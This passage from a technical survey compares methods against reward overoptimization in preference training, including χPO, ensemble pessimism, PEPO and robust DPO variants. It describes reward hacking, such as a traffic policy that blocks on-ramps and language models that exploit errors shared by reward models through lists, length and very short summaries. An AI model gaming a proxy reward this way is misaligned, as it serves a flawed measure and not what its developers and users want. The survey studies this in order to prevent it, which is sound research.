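On this single prompt, the KL penalty can do nearly as well as χPO if β is tuned. With β near 0.55, the KL solution has a true value of 0.34, against about 0.37 for χPO at its own best setting. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally frequent prompt to show that tuning β isn't enough in general. On the new prompt, the reference policy gives half its probability to a response with a small reward and the other half to worthless ones. The small reward is log 2/(2 log n), where n is again the number of comparisons.

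The same β now has to be used for both prompts. If it is below 1/(2 log n), the policy overoptimizes on the original prompt, and the loss never falls below a fixed amount. If it is larger, the small reward barely changes the policy, which gives the better response at most two thirds of the time. The loss then shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, such as from a thousand to a million. χPO's loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to constants, so halving its bound requires only four times as many comparisons, from a thousand to four thousand. The result for the KL penalty applies to unlucky datasets like the one above, which Huang and colleagues show make up at least 6% of all datasets.

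### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another proposal, made in 2024 by the groups of Zhihan Liu, Shicong Cen and Adam Fisch, adds a supervised term to the DPO loss. The term encourages the policy to keep giving high probability to responses like those in the dataset. The theory behind this proposal starts from the pessimistic problem of finding the policy with the best value under the least favorable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well.

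This problem is hard to solve for language models, so the proposal reverses the order. It first finds the reward function under which the best policy gains the least, and then uses that policy. The reversed problem reduces to DPO plus the supervised term. The two orders are equivalent if the reward functions form a convex set, meaning the average of any two is also in the set. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks of a fixed design don't satisfy this condition.

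In their example, the two reward functions are mirror images, so they fit the unlucky dataset equally well and leave the same amount to gain. The supervised term has the same value for both resulting policies, so it can't break the tie, and the learner may still end up with the policy whose true value is 0.03. If the average of the two functions were also allowed, it would be the least favorable one. It gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, and the policy optimized for it at β = 0.1 has a true value of 0.50.

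The supervised term therefore offers no general guarantee, but it may still help in practice. Barla and colleagues compared χPO with DPO plus the supervised term, using data that the reference policy had not generated, so neither method's guarantee applied. Starting from Llama-3-8B, χPO won 70.7% of comparisons against the initial model, and DPO with the supervised term won 69.7%. Starting from Mistral-7B, the figures were 82.8% and 72.4%.

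### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. The reference policy was Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on the same task. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of wins, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the data.

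| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO are practically tied at β = 0.05 and one epoch, a usual setting for DPO. DPO does much worse with longer training, and at β = 0.005 it loses nearly every comparison after four epochs. χPO wins about half or more of its comparisons in every row.

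The same β doesn't mean the same amount of caution, however. χPO adds the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so it is stricter by design, and Huang and colleagues found that its policies stayed much closer to the reference. At each method's best setting in the table, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the error. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

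The results also don't fully follow the theory. χPO itself loses about eight points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05. After four epochs it does slightly better with the smaller β, although the theory associates a smaller β with more overoptimization. With three runs per setting, that difference could be chance. The theory describes the policy that minimizes the loss exactly and has no term for the number of epochs. Huang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and the one-billion-parameter model they used is small by current standards.

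### Rewards that are only correlated with the truth

So far, the case for the chi-squared penalty has assumed that the reward model is inaccurate because the data are limited. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) arrive at a similar penalty without this assumption. They study proxy rewards, including ones written by hand, that stand in for the designer's true goal. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because in ordinary traffic a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximize average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the highway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

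Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy as one whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behavior. Outside that behavior, the proxy may be wrong by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

Suppose we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. We can then write the proxy as

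proxy = ρ × truth + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where the noise is uncorrelated with the truth on the reference policy's behavior and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average noise by at most √(C(π) − 1), so

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(C(π) − 1)).

C(π) − 1 is twice the chi-squared divergence, so this bound leads to a penalty on the square root of the divergence. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy puts half its probability on one response. If that response had a reference probability of 10%, the bound guarantees a true gain once the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. At a reference probability of 1%, the proxy must rise by nearly 3 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

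In Huang and colleagues' theory, more data reduce ε, and the best β shrinks with it. Here the penalty depends on the correlation, which may stay below 1 however many comparisons developers collect, for example because the reward model can't represent the true reward. The theorem therefore covers reward error that remains even with unlimited data. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and restates the penalty's weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²).

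The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will improve on the reference, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that such a guarantee is hard to obtain in general. With a language model, for example, the proxy and the true reward may be correlated only because some prompts are easy and every answer to them scores well on both. The policy doesn't control which prompts it receives, and on any single prompt the proxy may contain no information about which answer is better.

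Their language-model experiment followed Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. Using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. The difference of 0.13 between their medians is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

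The difference was larger in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could choose nearly the same doses as the reference policy at each step and still push glucose levels far outside the healthy range over time. A chi-squared penalty on the choice of dose gave no improvement over the reference policy. Applying the penalty instead to the combinations of glucose level and dose that the policy reached cut the loss by about a third. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but differ for agents that take many actions in a row.

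### Limits of the guarantee

χPO's guarantee requires that the class of policies contain the optimum of the mixed objective for the true reward. This assumption, called realizability, amounts to assuming that some setting of the network's weights represents people's preferences exactly. The guarantee also requires that the reference policy wrote the data, a condition that Barla and colleagues' own method drops. Even the TL;DR experiment violated it, since the comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023.

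The amount of data the theorem requires also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Raising the maximum reward from 1 to 2 multiplies the data required by at least e⁴, or about 55. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose a response that is five points better 99.3% of the time and one that is six points better 99.8% of the time, so it takes many votes to tell the two apart. According to Huang and colleagues, all earlier guarantees of this kind have the same weakness.

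The most basic limit concerns preferences that no reward function can describe, such as majority preferences that form a cycle. There may then be no best response, so theorists look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy well isn't enough to find it. They construct two worlds in which the data cover such a policy with probability ratios of at most 2. For any learning method and any amount of data, the learned policy in at least one of these worlds loses to some rival more than 53% of the time on average.

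A learner with a reward function can estimate the quality of well-covered responses and ignore the rest, but when there is no reward function, a response can be judged only by how it compares with its rivals, including those the data do not cover. Huang and colleagues offer a version of χPO for this setting that repeatedly trains the policy against its own earlier versions. Its guarantee requires that, for any policy it might produce, the data cover a rival that performs nearly as well against that policy as the strongest rival does.

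## Pessimism through disagreement among models

χPO uses distance from the reference policy as a sign that evidence is missing, which is accurate only if the reference policy wrote the data. Another approach compares several reward models. If models trained separately on the same comparisons give a response very different scores, the data probably don't settle how good it is.

### Why separately trained models disagree

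Reward models that fit the same preference data must give similar scores to responses like those the data often compare. For other responses, the scores depend on accidents of training, such as the random initial weights and the order of the data. To measure this effect, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times.

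The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons from TL;DR, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them were used to pick the best of 64 new summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 26% if they came from different runs. The best summary scored 2.21 points above an average one under the model used to pick it, 1.96 points under other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points under models from different runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model used to pick the summary. Reinforcement learning against one of the models reduced the agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

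### What disagreement can't reveal

Models can also be wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of each model in an ensemble of J members as

error of member j = c + u_j,

where c is common to all members and u_j is specific to one. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

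expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. The common error c doesn't appear in the second formula. Two ensembles of five members show how misleading this can be:

| Errors | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Entirely separate | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

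The first ensemble has a tenth of the second's disagreement but five times its error variance. Adding members helps little here. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce error variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of members reduces it more than two independent ones would.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal an error that all members share. If every member overrates answers with lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really made answers one point better. Only outside information, such as a program that checks answers or a judge with unrelated errors, could distinguish the two cases.

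Optimization then favors responses that are overrated because of the remaining error. If the errors in the average score are roughly normal with variance v, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average. This bound is 2.9 standard deviations for 64 responses and 4.3 for 12,500.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

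- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Suppose five members score two responses as follows, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

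One member's mistake puts B ahead on the mean, so the mean is not a pessimistic rule. The other two rules put A ahead. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single formula.

Taking the minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. If five members' errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would overrate about 3% of responses, or about 390 out of 12,500, although the smallest of the five overestimates is usually modest. The variance rule is less conservative, but it depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the standard deviation instead.

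Taking the minimum is also unreliable because Bradley-Terry rewards include an arbitrary constant, which can differ between ensemble members. One member may score two answers 3 and 2, while another scores them 0 and −1. The difference is the same, but the second member supplies the minimum for both answers. It can still supply the minimum when the first member gives an answer a lower score because of a serious flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

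### A gold-reward test with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, using openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the final scoring layer. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels deliberately made wrong.

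With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's mean also raised the score, so part of the benefit came from averaging out noise rather than pessimism. But with noisy labels, optimizing the mean eventually led to overoptimization, while the two cautious rules avoided it even at n = 12,500.

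Overoptimization was harder to prevent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

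As the theory predicts, with noisy labels the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimized the variance rule. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning sign even among models that differ so little. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

### Separate pretraining and shared mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preferences. They compared ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model. The table gives win rates (%) against the initial policy, as judged by a larger reward model, when ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models chose the best response. The second task uses Anthropic's helpfulness data.

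| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning runs, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five fine-tuning runs, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Five fine-tuning runs, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Five pretraining runs, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining runs, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Five pretraining runs, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

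Separate pretraining helped under every rule. The cautious rules never beat the mean at this size, though they did slightly better on summaries with the smallest models. This suggests that diversity among the members matters more than how cautiously developers combine them.

The effect of diversity was clearer in reinforcement learning. On the summary task with 770-million-parameter models, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained against a single model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for those trained against the mean of the fine-tuning ensemble. It raised the score from 1.85 to 2.04 for those trained against the mean of the pretraining ensemble. With 220-million-parameter models, the same change lowered the score in all three cases, so separate pretraining didn't remove overoptimization either.

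These scores may still be too favorable, because the evaluator was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, showed more overoptimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for mistakes that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained them. The length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post both doubled. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, policies learned to write very short summaries and omit numbers.

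Pessimism is supposed to prevent reward errors like these, but the ensemble members agreed on them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Current uses of ensembles have the same limitation. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that ranks recommendations. The system trains each member of its ensemble on different batches and subtracts 0.01 standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The paper notes that this does not correct a bias shared by all members.

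### Caution from a single reward model

Keeping five reward models in memory during reinforcement learning is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper alternatives, such as giving one network several scoring layers or averaging the weights of several models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use one ordinary reward model instead. Its last layer turns a response into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The uncertainty of the score is

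b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b sets the overall size and M adds up the products eeᵀ over the training responses, plus a small constant matrix. M records how much data lies in each direction of the embedding space. Suppose there are two directions, with 100 training responses along the first and one along the second, and the constant matrix adds 1 to each. The uncertainty is then about 0.10b for a new response along the first direction and 0.71b along the second. It also grows with distance, so a response twice as far out is twice as uncertain, even if every model would agree on its score.

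This method makes the margin for linear models usable for language models by applying it to the last layer, the only one that is linear. Zhang and colleagues justify it for infinitely wide networks. It covers errors in the last layer's weights but not errors in the embedding, so a bad response's score can still look certain if its embedding resembles those of good responses.

In their tests, policies trained with this penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. They won 64% of comparisons and lost 26% on summaries, and won 39.5% and lost 31% on Anthropic's dialogue data. The reward models were similar in total size, but the single model was also better at judging responses, so the comparison shows which setup works better for a similar amount of memory, not how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.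 Zhang and colleagues got even better results by considering the worst plausible weights for the policy as a whole instead of penalizing each response separately.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds pessimism into the reward model. Its method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and a policy that imitates good summaries. PET repeatedly draws 64 responses from this policy, finds the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to a typical response's, while requiring the model to keep predicting the human comparisons correctly. Scores therefore fall mainly where the comparisons constrain them least.

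On TL;DR, with one-billion-parameter models, PPO without a KL penalty won only 7.2% of comparisons against human summaries when it optimized the ordinary reward model. With PET it won 40.8%, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference was 114, more than ten times the usual value. Adding a KL penalty raised the ordinary model's win rate to 40.2%. PET barely improved on that result, but it removed the need for a KL penalty and showed that a policy can move very far from the reference without losing quality.

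*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a separately trained estimate of how atypical a response is.

### PEPO

All these methods use a separate reward model. χPO doesn't, but developers often can't meet its condition on the data policy, because they train small models on responses from larger, proprietary ones, whose probabilities they can't obtain. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) for this situation.

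PEPO first splits the preference dataset into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. The loss for a pair is that of DPO with a positive number λ added:

−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) + λ).

With this addition, a smaller difference in implied reward can explain the same votes. In the theory, λ depends on how often each pair of answers occurs. If answer A beat answer B in 3 of 4 comparisons, ordinary DPO would imply a lead of 1.10 points for A. PEPO computes the lead as if A had lost two more comparisons, which reduces it to zero. If A had won 300 of 400, the lead would fall only from 1.10 to 1.08. In their language-model experiments, Barla and colleagues set λ to 0.1 throughout and found that its value made little difference.

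The main source of caution is the way PEPO combines the policies. Each policy π_ℓ has an implied reward of β log(π_ℓ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). PEPO takes the lowest of these rewards for each response and puts it into the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective:

π₀(y | x) × min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y | x)/π₀(y | x) = min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y | x).

The final probability of a response is therefore the lowest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. The full formula also includes a factor for each member and prompt, which removes the arbitrary constants. The reference policy cancels out of this step, though it still affects each member's training.

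Suppose one member of an ensemble gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and another gives them 60%, 5% and 35%. The minimums are 60%, 5% and 5%, which become 86%, 7% and 7% when rescaled to sum to 100%. The response on which the members agree gains probability at the expense of the other two.

Rescaling directly would require listing every possible response, which is infeasible, so PEPO samples instead. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability from the member that produced it. In the example, it accepts 70% of draws. Greater disagreement leads to more rejections, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many. A faster version takes the minimum for each token instead of for whole responses, which makes it more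 pessimistic because a different member can supply the minimum at each token.

### A guarantee without the data policy

Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee for settings with few enough prompts and responses to list in a table. They measure a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. Up to smaller factors, PEPO falls short of any comparison policy μ by at most

√(C(μ) × e^R × X × A² / n),

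where R is the maximum reward, X and A are the numbers of prompts and responses, and n is the number of comparisons. Here C(μ) measures how well the data policy, not the reference policy, covers μ. It appears in the bound, but developers don't need to know it or the data policy to run PEPO.

The proof follows the general argument for pessimistic learners, which needs an estimate that is almost never too high. Training each member of the ensemble on a separate part of the data provides one. A few wrong labels then mislead only one member, instead of every member as they would if all trained on the same data, and the others can keep the estimate down. For any pair of responses, the probability that every member overestimates the chance of a win is at most e^(−2L/7).

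The data PEPO needs grows with C(μ), while the data χPO needs grows with C(μ)² when C(μ) is unknown. Barla and colleagues calculate that DPO with a supervised term needs data in proportion to C(μ)⁴. However, χPO depends less on the number of responses, and its guarantee covers general classes of policies, not only tabular ones. Whether one method can combine the advantages of PEPO and χPO is an open problem.

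The theory also calls for far more members than ensembles use in practice. To rule out overestimates for all pairs at once, the ensemble size L must be at least 3.5 × log(XA²/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With one prompt, 20 responses and δ = 10%, that means 30 members. In a simulation with 20 responses, however, three members worked best, and larger ensembles learned more slowly because each member had less data. For all possible answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula would require more than 7,000 members. The theorem explains why the design makes sense, but its guarantee doesn't cover language model ensembles with two to four members.

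### A well-covered response that χPO distrusts

Barla and colleagues use an example with one prompt and three possible responses to show why it matters which policy generated the data. In the first version, the data policy and the reference policy are the same. In the second, the reference policy almost always gives a bad response.

| Response | Average reward | Data policy | Reference policy, second version |
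|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4% | 0.025% |
| Second | 1.5 | 93% | 0.025% |
| Third | 1 | 3% | 99.95% |

In the first version, the best response is common in the data and the other two are rare. Both χPO and PEPO beat DPO, which does badly because it can overrate the rare responses. A response with a half-point advantage wins only about 62% of comparisons, so after three comparisons the worse response is ahead about a third of the time.

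In the second version, DPO has the same problem and χPO fails for a different reason. The coverage coefficient of a policy that always gives the best response is 1.08 relative to the data policy, but 4,000 relative to the reference policy. χPO uses the second number, so it treats the response with the most evidence as if it had almost none. More data would not help, because even if χPO learned the half-point difference exactly, its objective with the example's β of 0.001 would give the best response a probability of only about 12%. PEPO finds the best response once the dataset is large enough, because its members agree about a response that appears many times in each member's training data.

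Barla and colleagues confirm the mechanism without DPO-style training by fitting rewards directly and comparing three ways to choose a response. Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can pick an overrated one. A chi-squared penalty with a weight of 40 keeps the policy near the bad reference, and even with exact rewards it would raise the probability of the best response only from 0.025% to 0.0253%. The method that works is choosing the response with the highest minimum reward across an ensemble.

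PEPO's success in the example also depends on the very small β. PEPO still has a KL penalty, and with β = 0.1, the value used in the language-model experiments, the ideal solution of its objective would give the best response a probability of less than 4%. A bad reference policy therefore still influences the result, even though PEPO doesn't assume that the reference policy generated the data.

### Results with language models

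For the language-model tests, Barla and colleagues used UltraFeedback and four initial models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Each PEPO member was a small set of additional weights on a shared model, so the ensemble needed little extra memory. Llama-3-70B judged answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The table gives the percentage of wins against the initial model, at each method's best epoch:

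| Initial model | PEPO, token by token | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then got much worse. PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady when it used three ensemble members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Stopping DPO early is not an easy substitute, because the loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to answer quality, and the epoch with the lowest loss was not the best one.

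PEPO leads χPO by four to six points, which is more than the standard errors, but those reflect only variation among prompts, and each method was trained only once. The table also compares an ensemble with single policies. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, plain averaging produced most or all of the benefit of an ensemble, so some of PEPO's lead may come from combining models rather than from taking the minimum. The members of PEPO's ensemble also share an underlying model and a reference policy, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

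PEPO shifts some of the computing time from training to use. With four members on separate processors, an epoch took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6. But sampling whole responses became very slow as training continued and the members diverged. Generating and judging the benchmark answers took about 80 hours on one type of processor, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights for further training, so it suits only the last stage of training.

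### Distance from a reference and disagreement among fits

The chi-squared penalty measures only distance from the reference policy, so it still applies when all the reward models share a mistake. If 8% of the reference policy's answers contain lists and training raises this to 50%, the coverage coefficient is at least 3.4, regardless of how the reward models score lists. But the penalty is the same whether the change is an improvement or a mistake.

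Disagreement measures how much the fitted scores or policies depend on the random seed or the sample of data. Using it doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses, and it lets a policy move far from the reference policy where the evidence is good. It fails when the models extrapolate in the same way. Last-layer uncertainty instead measures distance from the training responses, but only in the features that one reward model has learned.

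The choice between distance and disagreement therefore depends partly on where the responses came from. Distance is more dependable when developers generate the responses with their own initial model, while disagreement is more informative when they come from other models. Even then, a small KL penalty can limit the mistakes that all ensemble members share, as in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs.

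## Robustness to changed prompts and preferences

Neither distance from a reference policy nor disagreement among models reveals whether later users will ask other things or prefer other answers. Distributionally robust methods prepare for this external shift by training the policy for the worst data that an adversary could substitute for the training data:

minimize over π: maximum over P in the ambiguity set of the average loss of π on records from P.

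Each record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The loss is usually the DPO loss. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within distance ρ (the radius) of the observed data. A radius of zero gives ordinary training.

The methods differ mainly in what the adversary may change. We can compare them using the earlier case, in which 70 annotators prefer a long answer and 30 prefer a short one. The margin m is how much more implied reward a policy gives the long answer than the short one. Ordinary DPO fits m = 0.85.

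### Changing whole records

Xu and colleagues let the adversary change every part of a record and measure closeness in two ways. Their first method, KLDPO, uses KL divergence. This divergence is infinite if the adversary uses a record that isn't in the dataset, so the adversary can only change how much each recorded pair counts. KLDPO repeats three steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss of each pair.
2. Give each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
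3. Update the policy to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose three pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. With τ = 0.5, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the average loss rises from 0.70 under equal weights to 0.99. A smaller τ shifts more weight to the pair with the highest loss, as a larger radius would.

In the 70–30 example, when the margin is m, a vote for the short answer has a loss exactly m higher than a vote for the long one. KLDPO therefore multiplies the relative weight of votes for the short answer by exp(m/τ), which moves the policy toward treating the two answers equally. The best margin satisfies m = 0.85 − m/τ, so it is 0.42 with τ = 1, half of DPO's, and only 0.08 with τ = 0.1.

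The second method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary may now alter each record slightly, which creates records that nobody collected. If the adversary moves the records by small steps with a root-mean-square length of at most ρ, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the average loss rises by at most about ρ times the root-mean-square size of the loss's derivative. WDPO adds this amount to the DPO loss at every update:

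WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is ρ times the root-mean-square size, over all pairs, of the derivative of each pair's loss with respect to its input.

The penalty is large when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot. Tokens are discrete, so the derivative of the loss can be taken only with respect to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Updating the policy then requires differentiating that derivative, which takes a lot of computation, and for their largest model Xu and colleagues report results only for KLDPO.

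### Three experiments

Xu and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to a clean test of preference shift. They trained GPT-2 models on preferences from a reward that was 10% anger and 90% fear, then evaluated them on rewards with increasing shares of anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and much worse farther away, where KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and beat it. Some of this stability may come from smaller margins, which keep the policy closer to the reference policy. A larger β in ordinary DPO also does this.

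The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues labeled pairs by an equal mixture of two objectives, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for four epochs, and evaluated it on five objectives. They did this for three mixtures, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five objectives each time. For one mixture, the five objectives included the two used in training. Training for robustness to other preferences should normally lower scores on the original ones, so the gain on those two suggests that the robust methods also reduced ordinary overfitting.

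The third experiment used pairs labeled by ArmoRM's overall score and tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. One of these, IFEval, checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the others test reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives scores in percent for some of the models.

| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
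|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO, 2 epochs | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, DPO, 4 epochs | 48 | 34 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 17 |
| 1B, DPO, 6 epochs | 48 | 33 | 6 | 26 | 33 | 17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρ = 0.01 | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

DPO did best with two epochs of training and got slightly worse with more. The robust 1B models were trained for two epochs, so early stopping doesn't explain why they beat DPO on IFEval.

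But these gains are weak evidence of robustness to preference shift. The benchmarks have correct answers or instructions that a program can check, and they don't include a second group of people with different tastes. They mostly measure how much ability a model keeps after preference training. The 8B model's 3% on MATH suggests that DPO damaged it in this setup. Jian and Yang trained the same model for one epoch with ordinary DPO, which has no adversary, on different ArmoRM-labeled data. It scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on the hard MATH problems, close to KLDPO's result.

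If developers apply the formula as written, a small τ puts nearly all the weight in a batch on the pair with the highest loss. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used for some of the larger models, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets almost 500 million times as much weight.

### Convergence and regression

Robustness also seemed to require far more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned by KLDPO and WDPO approach the best robust parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO approaches its own optimum at n^(−1/2). Halving the error would therefore take 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. The proof assumes that the policy is built from known features and that the data cover all of them.

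Sahu and Wells show that the slower rate came from the method of proof. Xu and colleagues first bounded the error in the loss and then converted it into an error in the parameters, which takes the square root of the bound. By analyzing the derivative of the robust loss directly, Sahu and Wells obtain n^(−1/2) for KLDPO and WDPO too, under some additional technical conditions. They also fill a gap in the earlier proof, which showed that the measured loss is accurate for a policy fixed in advance but applied this result to a policy chosen from the same data.

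Both rates describe how far the policy is from the robust optimum for a chosen ambiguity set. More data bring the policy closer to that optimum, but they don't show whether the set includes future users' preferences.

Sahu and Wells also propose their own method, DRO-REBEL, which modifies an existing algorithm called REBEL. In each round, the current policy π_t writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The update then fits the new policy π by least squares, so that

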